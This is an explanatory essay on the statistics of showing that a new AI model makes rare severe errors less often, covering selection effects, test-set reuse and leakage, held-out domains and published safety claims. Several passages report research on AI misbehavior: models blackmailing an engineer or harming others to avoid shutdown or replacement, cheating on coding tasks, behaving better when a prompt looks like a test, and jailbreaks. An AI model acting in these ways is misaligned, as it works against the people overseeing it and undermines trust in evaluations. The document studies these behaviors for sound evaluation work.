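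The timing of a comparison can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 new conversations every month, finds 10 severe errors on average, and starts a safety project whenever the count reaches 16. Chance alone produces a count of 16 or more in about 5% of months, and the average count in those months is 17. The next month's count averages 10, a drop of about 40%, even if the project has no effect.

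### Picking the best of many variants

Developers usually train or configure several versions of a new model and release the one that tests best. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, all exactly as safe as the old model, and each is expected to make 10 severe errors in its test. The counts vary by chance, and the lowest of the 20 is typically about 5, which looks like a halving. The lowest count is 3 or fewer 19% of the time, whereas a single version would do that well only 1% of the time. The plain case's result of 10 against 3 could therefore easily come from a developer who reported the best of 20 equally safe versions.

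The false reduction is larger when errors are rarer, because small counts vary more in relative terms:

| Errors expected from each variant | Average count for the best of 20 | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 54% |
| 100 | 82 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 941 | 6% |

With 3 expected errors per variant, the best variant makes none in 64% of comparisons. Picking the best variant would hardly change the measured error rate on an ordinary benchmark where each model gives a thousand wrong answers.

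Choosing the variant with the fewest errors is still reasonable, but its count in that test tends to understate its true error rate. Even if one of the 20 variants had half the true error rate of the others, this method would choose it less than half the time.

The best solution is to test the winner again on new cases and report only that result. If the developer can't run a second test, a correction for multiple comparisons also works, as long as all the variants were fixed before testing began. With 20 variants, Bonferroni's rule lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, so a winner with no errors is significantly better only if the old model made at least 10 errors, instead of 6. The developer has to count every version that could have been the winner, including different training seeds, saved checkpoints and system prompts.

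### Reusing a test set during development

That correction no longer works once the results for one version influence the design of the next. Suppose severe errors come from 1,000 different kinds of dangerous prompt, each of which occurs once in a million conversations and always causes an error. The error rate is 0.1%, and a test set of 10,000 conversations contains about 10 of the 1,000 kinds. The developer studies the 10 errors, fixes 7 of them with specific instructions, and runs the same test again. It now shows 3 errors, a 70% reduction. But the developer has fixed only 7 of the 1,000 kinds, so the true rate has fallen by 0.7%.

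A developer can overfit to a test set without looking at individual cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 random attributes. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 kept back for testing, called the holdout set. The analyst discarded any attribute whose correlation with the label had a different sign in the two sets or was too weak in either, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Using the holdout set only to check attributes one at a time was enough to fit the classifier to it.

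Keeping test data secret doesn't fully protect it, because every reported score reveals a little about the data. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged this risk after about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. AI agents can now get solutions scored repeatedly without human effort. *BAITBENCH* (2026), for instance, instructs coding agents to edit a solution, score it on a public test set and repeat until their time runs out.

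### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst consult a holdout set many times without overfitting to it. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. Each query asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases on which a model makes a severe error. The algorithm works as follows:

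1. Fix a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B before the first query.
2. For each query, calculate the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, return the training-set average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
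5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single case in the holdout set. This property is called differential privacy. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual cases can't tailor a model to them.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average. For m queries, the number of holdout cases has to be at least some constant times

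(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask an enormous number as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

The τ² term is a problem for severe errors because telling an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% requires answers accurate to about 0.025 percentage points. With 100 queries, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula, including its constants, gives a holdout set of about 220 billion conversations. This is a worst-case bound, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend such settings for direct use. Their simulation used a threshold of 4 percentage points, which prevented overfitting. But with that threshold and a severe error rate of 0.1%, the algorithm would almost always return the training-set rate, even if the developer had overfitted until that rate was zero.

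*The Ladder* (2015) proposes a simpler method, a competition leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a similar weakness in this method, which can overfit severely when the sample is small. A test for rare errors may have the same problem even with many conversations, because few of them contain errors.

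### Simpler protections

A developer who wants to measure rare errors will usually do better with a locked final test, which means using one set of cases freely during development and keeping a second set out of reach until the model is final. The second set gives one valid result. If the developer changes the model because of that result, the set becomes development data, and the next claim needs a new one. Each new set requires a lot of data, since confirming the plain case's 70% reduction takes about 21,000 conversations per model each time.

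If the test reports only "pass" or "fail", the developer can safely reuse it a limited number of times. Suppose a model passes by making no severe errors in 30,000 hidden conversations. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits up to ten such models, each revised after the last one failed, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. Multiplying by ten is valid even though each model depends on the earlier results, because the developer sees only "fail" before the first pass, so the whole sequence of models could have been written down in advance. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument. To keep the total risk at 5%, each attempt can have only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which requires about 53,000 conversations instead of 30,000. The argument would no longer hold if the test also revealed which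 conversations failed.

Registering a plan in advance protects against choices the developer might make after seeing the results. For severe errors, the plan should specify the two models, the severity threshold, the unit of exposure, the source of the cases, the number of cases or errors at which testing stops, and the statistical test. It should also record how many variants the developer has already tried and on which data.

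An evaluation planned in advance can still treat two models unequally. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), which includes a pre-registered experiment, reports that a limit on output length cut off a more verbose model's work and created a false difference between models. The same problem occurred three more times within days after it was fixed. In a test for severe errors, such a limit could make a wordier new model look safer by cutting off its answers before the harmful part. The developer should therefore compare how often each model's answers reach the limit.

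Another check is to put the old model through the whole procedure as if it were the new one. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking, before a test is used to approve releases, whether it raises false alarms when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Qwen3-8B failed to solve 25 competition math problems in 128 attempts each. Given another 128 attempts at each, with no training in between, it solved 7 of them, so a common measure of new ability counted 28% of the problems as learned. Each of the seven was solved by a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers removed them all, but over 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still gave an average false gain of 5.8%.

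Safety scores in the same study also changed by chance. In a test with 10 prompts, the model refused harmful requests 10 percentage points less often after training, but a test with 50 prompts did not confirm this drop. One no-change run is too few to show how large such false effects can be. For the math problems, estimates based on four runs of the untrained model ranged from 2% to 10%, and they became stable only with about nine runs.

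### How much damage reuse has done

Reusing a test set has often done less damage in practice than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and retested a wide range of published models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

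Each percentage point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old sets, later models should have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops in accuracy on the new sets mainly to slightly harder images. Changing only how they selected images from the same pool moved average ImageNet accuracy by about 14 points. They could not rule out that reusing the old sets had lowered accuracy on new images by a similar amount for every model.

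Their figures also allow a comparison of error rates, which matter more here than rankings. On the old CIFAR-10 set, the best model made 75% fewer errors than an older one (1.6% against 6.5%). On the new set, it made 70% fewer (4.5% against 14.8%). The relative reduction was almost as large on the new set, even though the best model's error rate nearly tripled.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly submit predictions. Kaggle shows them their scores on one part of the test set and uses the other part for the final ranking. Some competitions had tens of thousands of submissions, but the two scores generally agreed closely, and any overfitting among the top submissions usually inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had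 very small test sets or test sets whose two parts were not comparable.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues that participants can easily overfit to the public scores. But some of its main examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so they show that large gaps occur but not that such gaps are common.

These findings are weaker evidence about severe errors. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting, but their advice concerns accuracy. A system usually makes hundreds or thousands of errors on a test that size, but it would make only about ten severe errors at a rate of 0.1%. A distortion of one percentage point hardly matters when accuracy is 80%, but it is ten times that severe error rate.

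Rankings can also fail to carry over to new cases when a model relies on misleading cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that had learned to look for the tube could score well on similar images and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who had not yet been treated.

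### Leaked test items in language models

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test. Suppose 70% of the prompts in a 10,000-prompt safety test enter the new model's training data together with approved answers. If the model has memorized those answers, it can make severe errors only on the other 3,000 prompts. At the old rate of 0.1%, it makes about 3 errors instead of 10. The measured error rate falls by about 70%, as it would after a real improvement, although the model is no safer on prompts it hasn't seen.

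Leakage on this scale does occur. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a question from a benchmark, some models answered it and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, the programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In one HumanEval problem, it even reproduced a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

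The paper then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment measures inflation only roughly, because a model might have solved some leaked problems anyway, and the strict matching rule misses items that a model only partly memorized. Still, leakage affected some language models far more than others, whereas years of reuse left the ranking of image classifiers nearly intact.

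Test rules can leak as well as questions. In the same study, an automated judge checked whether coding agents stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to do so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 1. One task asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale without giving any vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Likewise, an agent that has learned what a safety test checks for can avoid those errors and still make others.

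Small changes to familiar tasks can expose some of this. On 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5.

Other gains do appear on new tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on five independent sets of tasks. The improvement was also significant on the three sets released after they collected the training data (p = 0.004), so copying from the published tests can't explain it.

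A developer who suspects leakage can write new prompts of the same kind and run both the old and the new model on both sets of prompts. The comparison needs the old model because the new prompts may be harder, as they were for the image classifiers. If the new model's advantage disappears on the new prompts, the original reduction was probably limited to the old prompts. Because severe errors are rare, this check needs as many conversations as any other comparison of rare error rates.

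## What do held-out domains test, and how many are needed?

A held-out domain is a subject area, task type or setting that a developer keeps out of training, tuning and model selection and uses only for the final test. The developer needs one to find out whether a model has improved on more than the kind of prompt already tested. Testing the model on new prompts of that kind can reveal that it memorized the old ones, but training may have taught it to handle only that kind.

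Two models can learn from the same examples and still behave differently in other domains. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents, then trained both on the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Testing the two copies only on cheese would not have revealed this difference.

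### Four levels of separation

Held-out tests vary in how far they are from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid severe errors on questions about drug doses:

| What is new in the test | Example | What fewer errors would support |
|---|---|---|
| Items | More dose questions from the same source | The model learned more than the training questions |
| Templates | Dose questions from another source, in another format | The improvement doesn't depend on one wording or format |
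| Subject areas | Questions about electrical safety or law | The improvement extends beyond medicine |
| Settings | An agent that enters prescriptions with software tools | The improvement carries over from answers to actions |

A good result in one row gives little reason to expect a good result in the rows below it, and a test can combine several rows. Many results that researchers call "held-out" belong in the top row. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch meant to restore safety in fine-tuned models. They set aside about 60% of each of 15 public benchmarks for fitting the patch and reported results on the rest. Those results support a claim about unseen prompts from the same 15 benchmarks, but not about prompts from other benchmarks.

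*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a safeguard built from two collections of harmful requests and tested on a third, which covers different kinds of threat. A different AI model also turned the test tasks into multi-step plans, so the safeguard could not succeed just by learning the style of the model that wrote its training data.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) held out individual questions in one test and whole domains in another. For sycophancy, they trained and tested on different questions about the same 57 subjects. For safety warnings, such as the risk of a toddler choking on a whole cherry tomato, they trained and tested on separate safety domains. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on sycophancy in all three models. On safety warnings,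 the only one of the two tests that gives evidence about new subjects, it did better in two models and about the same in the third.

The same study shows how an easy held-out set can hide a difference between methods. On 100 new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), ordinary fine-tuning and the new method both cut the attackers' success rate from 32–38% to 0–4%. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. According to their results table, these attackers succeeded on 17% and 12% of harmful requests in two of the models with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0% and 1% with the new method. The paper's text gives lower figures for ordinary fine-tuning.

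A developer can also hold out the judge. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on 72 new tasks, using a different judge from the one whose scores were used in training.

### Teaching Claude Why

How much the test differs from the training data can change the conclusion. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic models that took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on the main test, which averaged results from three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime).

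The researchers first trained the model on cases similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these transcripts helped surprisingly little. To improve the responses, the researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect human decisions, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for a choice.

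| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, better responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, better responses, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar cases eventually achieved a 95% reduction on the main test. But it did not reduce misalignment on a held-out automated audit, which looks for a wider range of bad behavior. A developer who used only the main test would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

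The advice data in the last row is much less like the test. A user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI only talks about it, without using tools or taking actions. This data matched the best result with 1/28 as many tokens, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. But using data unlike the test was not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19%.

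Other training that was unlike the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training made the rate on the main test fall faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the task.

Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had not included such cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Those experiments cover one developer's models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones.

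### Transfer from chat to tools and from health to code

Li and colleagues also tested transfer to a new setting. Before fine-tuning, their method trains the model on documents that discuss the developer's rules for its behavior and the reasons for them. Fine-tuning uses single questions and answers, with no tools. In the test, an agent with a company email account discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm to prevent this.

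| Model | Before | Chat training with written reasoning | Documents, then chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These figures are averages over four training runs. Chat training alone cut the rate by 74% in one model but only 29% in the other. A developer who had tested only one model could have badly misjudged how well chat training transfers.

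The broadest of these studies is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They wrote conversations that each call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or caution about risks, in one of 12 domains. They then trained a model with these conversations in place of 5% of its reinforcement learning data, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and the improvement was significant on 30. It did significantly worse on 3.

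They then separated training and test by subject. A model that received only the health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of these, which gives the model a coding task it can't complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. Overlap in subject matter therefore can't explain all the gains.

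Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked simpler explanations. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gains. The new model refused 24% of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the other model, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only cases that neither model refused. Their error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so the study is weaker evidence about the method than one would expect from its 53 evaluations.

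### The number of domains is the sample size

A claim that a training method makes severe errors rarer in general applies to domains that the developer has not tested. Each tested domain counts as one observation for that claim, however many prompts it contains. Prompts from one domain tend to improve or worsen together, so each domain is treated as a cluster in calculating the design effect.

The simplest analysis is the sign test, which uses only whether the error rate rose or fell in each domain. It treats each domain as a coin toss, just as the exact conditional test treats each error, so the same minimum applies. A developer needs at least six domains for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and with six, all of them must improve. With more domains, a few can get worse:

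| Domains tested | Must improve | p-value | Power if 80% of domains improve | Power if 90% improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 26% | 53% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.039 | 44% | 77% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 56% | 89% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 80% | 99% |

The power figures assume that the test gets the direction of the effect right in every domain. Even then, a six-domain test would usually fail to detect a method that works in 80% of domains. About 12 domains are enough to detect a method that works almost everywhere, and about 20 are enough for one that works in 80% of domains.

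Kutasov and colleagues' main test has three scenarios. If all three improved, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. A t-test on the logarithms of the rate ratios also uses the size of each change, so it can reach significance with fewer domains. But it assumes these logarithms are normally distributed, which nobody can check with three or four domains.

### Rare errors within each domain

Suppose a developer tests both models on 5,000 prompts in each of ten domains, and the old model's severe error rate is 1 in 1,000 in all of them. The old model then makes an average of five errors per domain, and in only 38% of domains does it make at least six, the minimum needed for a significant difference.

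If the new model's true rate is half the old one's, the exact test will show a significant reduction in any one domain only about 7% of the time. If the rate has doubled in a domain, the test will detect the increase about 18% of the time. Detecting a halving usually takes 47,000 prompts per model, so detecting it separately in each of ten domains would take 470,000 per model.

Small counts also weaken the sign test. Even if the true rate halves in every domain, the new model will make fewer errors in a given domain only 77% of the time, the same number 10% of the time, and more 13% of the time. In a six-domain test, it would make fewer errors in all six domains only about 21% of the time.

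Researchers who study transfer mostly avoid this problem by using tests that provoke failures. If the old model fails on 20% of prompts, about 200 prompts per model are enough to detect a halving of that rate in one domain. So most of the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that improvements can transfer comes from tests that models often fail. Reductions in rare errors in ordinary use may transfer differently.

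### Pooling the domains

The ten domains together do contain enough errors. The developer can expect about 50 from the old model and 25 from the new one, close to the 71 needed to detect a halving. But simply adding up the counts can mislead if the models had different mixes of domains. In this example, neither model is safer in either domain:

| Domain | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 errors in 8,000 (0.20%) | 4 errors in 2,000 (0.20%) |
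| Coding | 1 error in 2,000 (0.05%) | 4 errors in 8,000 (0.05%) |
| Total | 17 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

The totals suggest a 53% reduction, but the new model only had more of the safer prompts. A stratified rate ratio compares the models within each domain before combining the results. The usual version, named after Mantel and Haenszel, is

R = Σ [x₁ᵢN₀ᵢ/(N₀ᵢ + N₁ᵢ)] ÷ Σ [x₀ᵢN₁ᵢ/(N₀ᵢ + N₁ᵢ)],

where x₀ᵢ and x₁ᵢ are the old and new models' errors in domain i, and N₀ᵢ and N₁ᵢ are their exposures. Here both sums are 3.2 + 0.8 = 4, so the rate ratio is 1. If both models face the same prompts, the formula reduces to the ratio of the total errors.

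A stratified ratio combines results from all the tested domains, and the domains with the most errors affect it most. Suppose errors fall from 40 to 10 in one domain but rise from 4 to 5, 3 to 4, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 in four others. The total falls from 50 to 24, a highly significant reduction of 52%. Without the largest domain, the total rises from 10 to 14. The developer should recalculate the ratio with each domain left out in turn, to see whether one of them accounts for the result.

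Pooling different kinds of error hides information in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and dangerous advice, in models fine-tuned on narrow harmful tasks. Some models had almost the same overall rate of misalignment but very different mixtures of misbehavior.

### Predicting the result in a new domain

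People who plan to use a model in an untested domain need to know both the average rate ratio and how much it varies between domains. Suppose the ratios in six domains are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each measured precisely. Errors fell in all six, so the sign test is significant. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.79.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the ratio for one new domain is likely to fall. If μ is the average logarithm of the ratio, SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation between domains, the interval is

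μ ± t √(τ² + SE²),

where t is 2.57 for six domains. In this example, μ is −0.81, τ is 0.55 and SE is 0.23, so the interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.10 to 2.0. The method clearly works on average, but errors in the next domain could still double.

Testing more domains narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 20 domains and the same spread, the confidence interval would be 0.34 to 0.57, but the prediction interval would still be 0.14 to 1.4. Only a method that works more consistently across domains could bring the upper end of the prediction interval well below 1.

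When errors are rare, the spread between domains is also hard to measure. If the old system makes five errors on 5,000 prompts in each domain and the new one makes two or three, chance alone gives the logarithm of each domain's error ratio a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. That is more than the true spread in the example, so the developer must subtract the expected effect of chance to estimate τ. With ten such domains, the estimate would be very rough.

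### How much domains differ, and who chooses them

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models gave substantive help with harmful requests in seven areas. Each model responded three times to each of the 20 scenarios in an area. The average rate was 15% for human trafficking and 86% for designing surveillance. One model, Gemma 3, helped with 8% of the trafficking requests and 93% of the surveillance requests.

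Results also varied widely within areas. In labor, the models never helped exploit migrants, but they helped monitor workers 84% of the time. The area accounted for 36% of the variation in harmfulness scores, the scenario within an area for 26%, and the model for only 15%. A held-out domain therefore needs many different scenarios, or the result will depend on the few it happens to include. Bugaud used Gemma 3 as the main judge and had no human check the grades, although a second AI judge mostly agreed with it.

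These figures measure how often models fail, not how much training reduces failures, so they can't be used to estimate τ. They do show that the result of a held-out test depends heavily on which domains the developer picks. The average failure rate was about 22% in the four domains with dedicated criminal laws and 78% in the two without them. In a follow-up with five commercial models, every model had a failure rate of zero for trafficking, corruption and election offenses, so a developer who held out those three domains could not have detected any improvement.

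Both the sign test and the prediction interval assume that the tested domains are a random sample of the domains the claim covers. Bugaud chose the seven areas to differ in legal status and does not present them as a sample of all safety problems. There is no complete list of domains to sample from, but a developer can list the categories of use in its traffic and draw the test domains from them at random before training starts. The claim then covers the categories on that list.

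Choosing domains after seeing the results invalidates the test. If errors fall in six domains and rise in two, the p-value is 0.29. If the developer then excludes the two domains where errors rose, the p-value drops to 0.03.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

A developer who keeps many domains out of training gives up data that might have made the model safer. Leave-one-domain-out testing reduces this loss. With ten domains, the developer trains ten versions of the model, each on a different set of nine, and tests each version on the domain left out.

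The ten versions share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent. The procedure also tests the training method rather than the released model. If the final model is trained on all ten domains, none of them is held out for it.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) held out four datasets at a time, which takes less computation than holding out one at a time. Their system produces a small safety filter for any fine-tuned copy of a language model. They fine-tuned two models on 22 datasets, built the system with copies from 18 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated this with two other groups of four. Without the filter, the average rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts ranged from 19% to 31% across models and benchmarks. With it, the rate was below 1% for all 12 held-out datasets.

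However, each group of four test datasets came from different categories of task, so similar datasets remained in training. When Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, was in the test group, two other instruction collections were still among the 18 training datasets. When the researchers removed the whole instruction-following category from training, the harmful rate rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. To support a claim about new categories, a developer therefore has to leave whole categories out of training.

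### Hidden overlap

Domains with different names can still share material. Domingues and colleagues give the example of a model trained to write insecure code and then tested on dangerous requests, some of which ask for malware. They sorted 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and removed every item in the same area as the training data. If fewer than 100 items remained for a kind of misbehavior, they dropped that kind from the comparison.

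One item can also belong to two domains. To test transfer from one category of harm to another, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes any training or test request that fits both categories. An AI model first sorted the training requests, and people checked the results. Each comparison went ahead only if at least 50 training examples were left.

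Tasks on different topics can still depend on the same skills. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of deceptive reasoning, a test of cheating at code and their own training on truthfulness may all depend partly on the same tendency to be honest. They see this as part of their hypothesis, since they hope to train a general tendency. But it means their 53 evaluations provide fewer than 53 independent pieces of evidence. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of about 0.1. If the gains from training were correlated to the same degree, 53 evaluations would provide as much evidence as about nine independent ones.

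The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* also had an indirect link to the test. Kutasov and colleagues began generating it by describing the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The conversations don't resemble the blackmail scenario, but they were meant to address the same fault. The result therefore shows transfer to a new setting but is weaker evidence about faults that nobody had in mind.

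### Held-out sets wear out

A domain stops being held out once its results influence training. Losing a domain matters more than losing a prompt, because a developer can usually write more prompts but will run out of distinct domains. If each claim needs six domains, a reserve of 12 is enough for two claims.

Picking the best of many variants is a risk here too. If a developer tests 20 training mixtures on the same six domains and none has a real effect, each still has a 1 in 64 chance of improving all six by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 27% if their results are independent. The reusable holdout needs large samples, so it can't protect a set of six domains.

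Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared the datasets on the same three scenarios. The advice data was the best distant dataset they found, so its 1% may partly reflect selection. Its better result on the audit is reassuring, because the audit covers much more than those scenarios.

Tests also become less useful when models stop failing them. As Li and colleagues increased the amount of chat training with written reasoning, the misalignment rate it produced on Qwen3-32B approached zero, as did the rate for their own method. The test could no longer show which method was better, and they concluded that harder tests were needed. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because later models may have seen it in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining was complete before the blackmail scenario became public.

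### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. If the developer writes the tests for all the held-out domains in a similar style, the model could improve in every domain without becoming safer in real use. Adding more domains tested in the same style does not solve this problem.

Real conversations are a better check. Of the 53 evaluations in OpenAI's study, 16 used data from real use, and the new model improved on 14 of these. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The model's ability to recognize tests could explain part of that gap, but so could differences in topic or difficulty. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that at least part of the improvement carries over to realistic use, but do not rule out that recognizing tests had some effect.

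Artificial scenarios can also make a model misbehave more than it would in real use. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. If training only taught a model not to treat the prompt as fiction, its measured rate of misbehavior would fall even if its behavior in real use stayed the same.

### When to train on the exact distribution

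Training on cases like those in the test is sometimes the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak. If a coding model writes code that compares secret tokens insecurely, its developer may only want to claim that this error is now rarer. The right test is then a set of new items from the target population, which is code that compares secret tokens. The sample size is the number of those items, so the developer doesn't need six domains.

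The developer first has to check that the fault is narrow by looking for related errors elsewhere in the old model. Kutasov and colleagues judged that blackmail was a symptom of a much broader problem, and that training on similar scenarios would probably remove only the symptom. Such training would also spoil the test as a warning sign, because a low blackmail rate would no longer suggest that the model behaves well in other situations. A developer who trains on the exact distribution therefore needs a different test for the broader problem.

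Narrow training can also change behavior far outside its subject, as emergent misalignment and OpenAI's health-only model show. Even if the developer claims a reduction in only one kind of severe error, it should check that other kinds have not become more common.

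## What do published claims of large reductions establish?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had made undesired responses in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less common. These figures show an improvement but cannot show how far severe errors fell. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures can now support the claim of a large reduction in injuries, including serious ones, but not yet in deaths.

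### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

The update covered three areas: severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships or obligations. For each area, OpenAI gave an estimate from production traffic (real use), ratings by clinicians, and automated scores on a challenge set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

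| Area | Reduction in production traffic | Reduction in clinicians' ratings | Compliance on challenge set | Reduction in non-compliance on challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The headline range of 65% to 80% comes from the production column alone. The production estimates count every response that does not "fully comply with desired behavior", which could include both a reply that encourages a delusion and one with a minor omission. None of the figures is a severe error rate, and OpenAI published no breakdown by severity, so the rate of the worst responses could have fallen by more or less than the overall rate.

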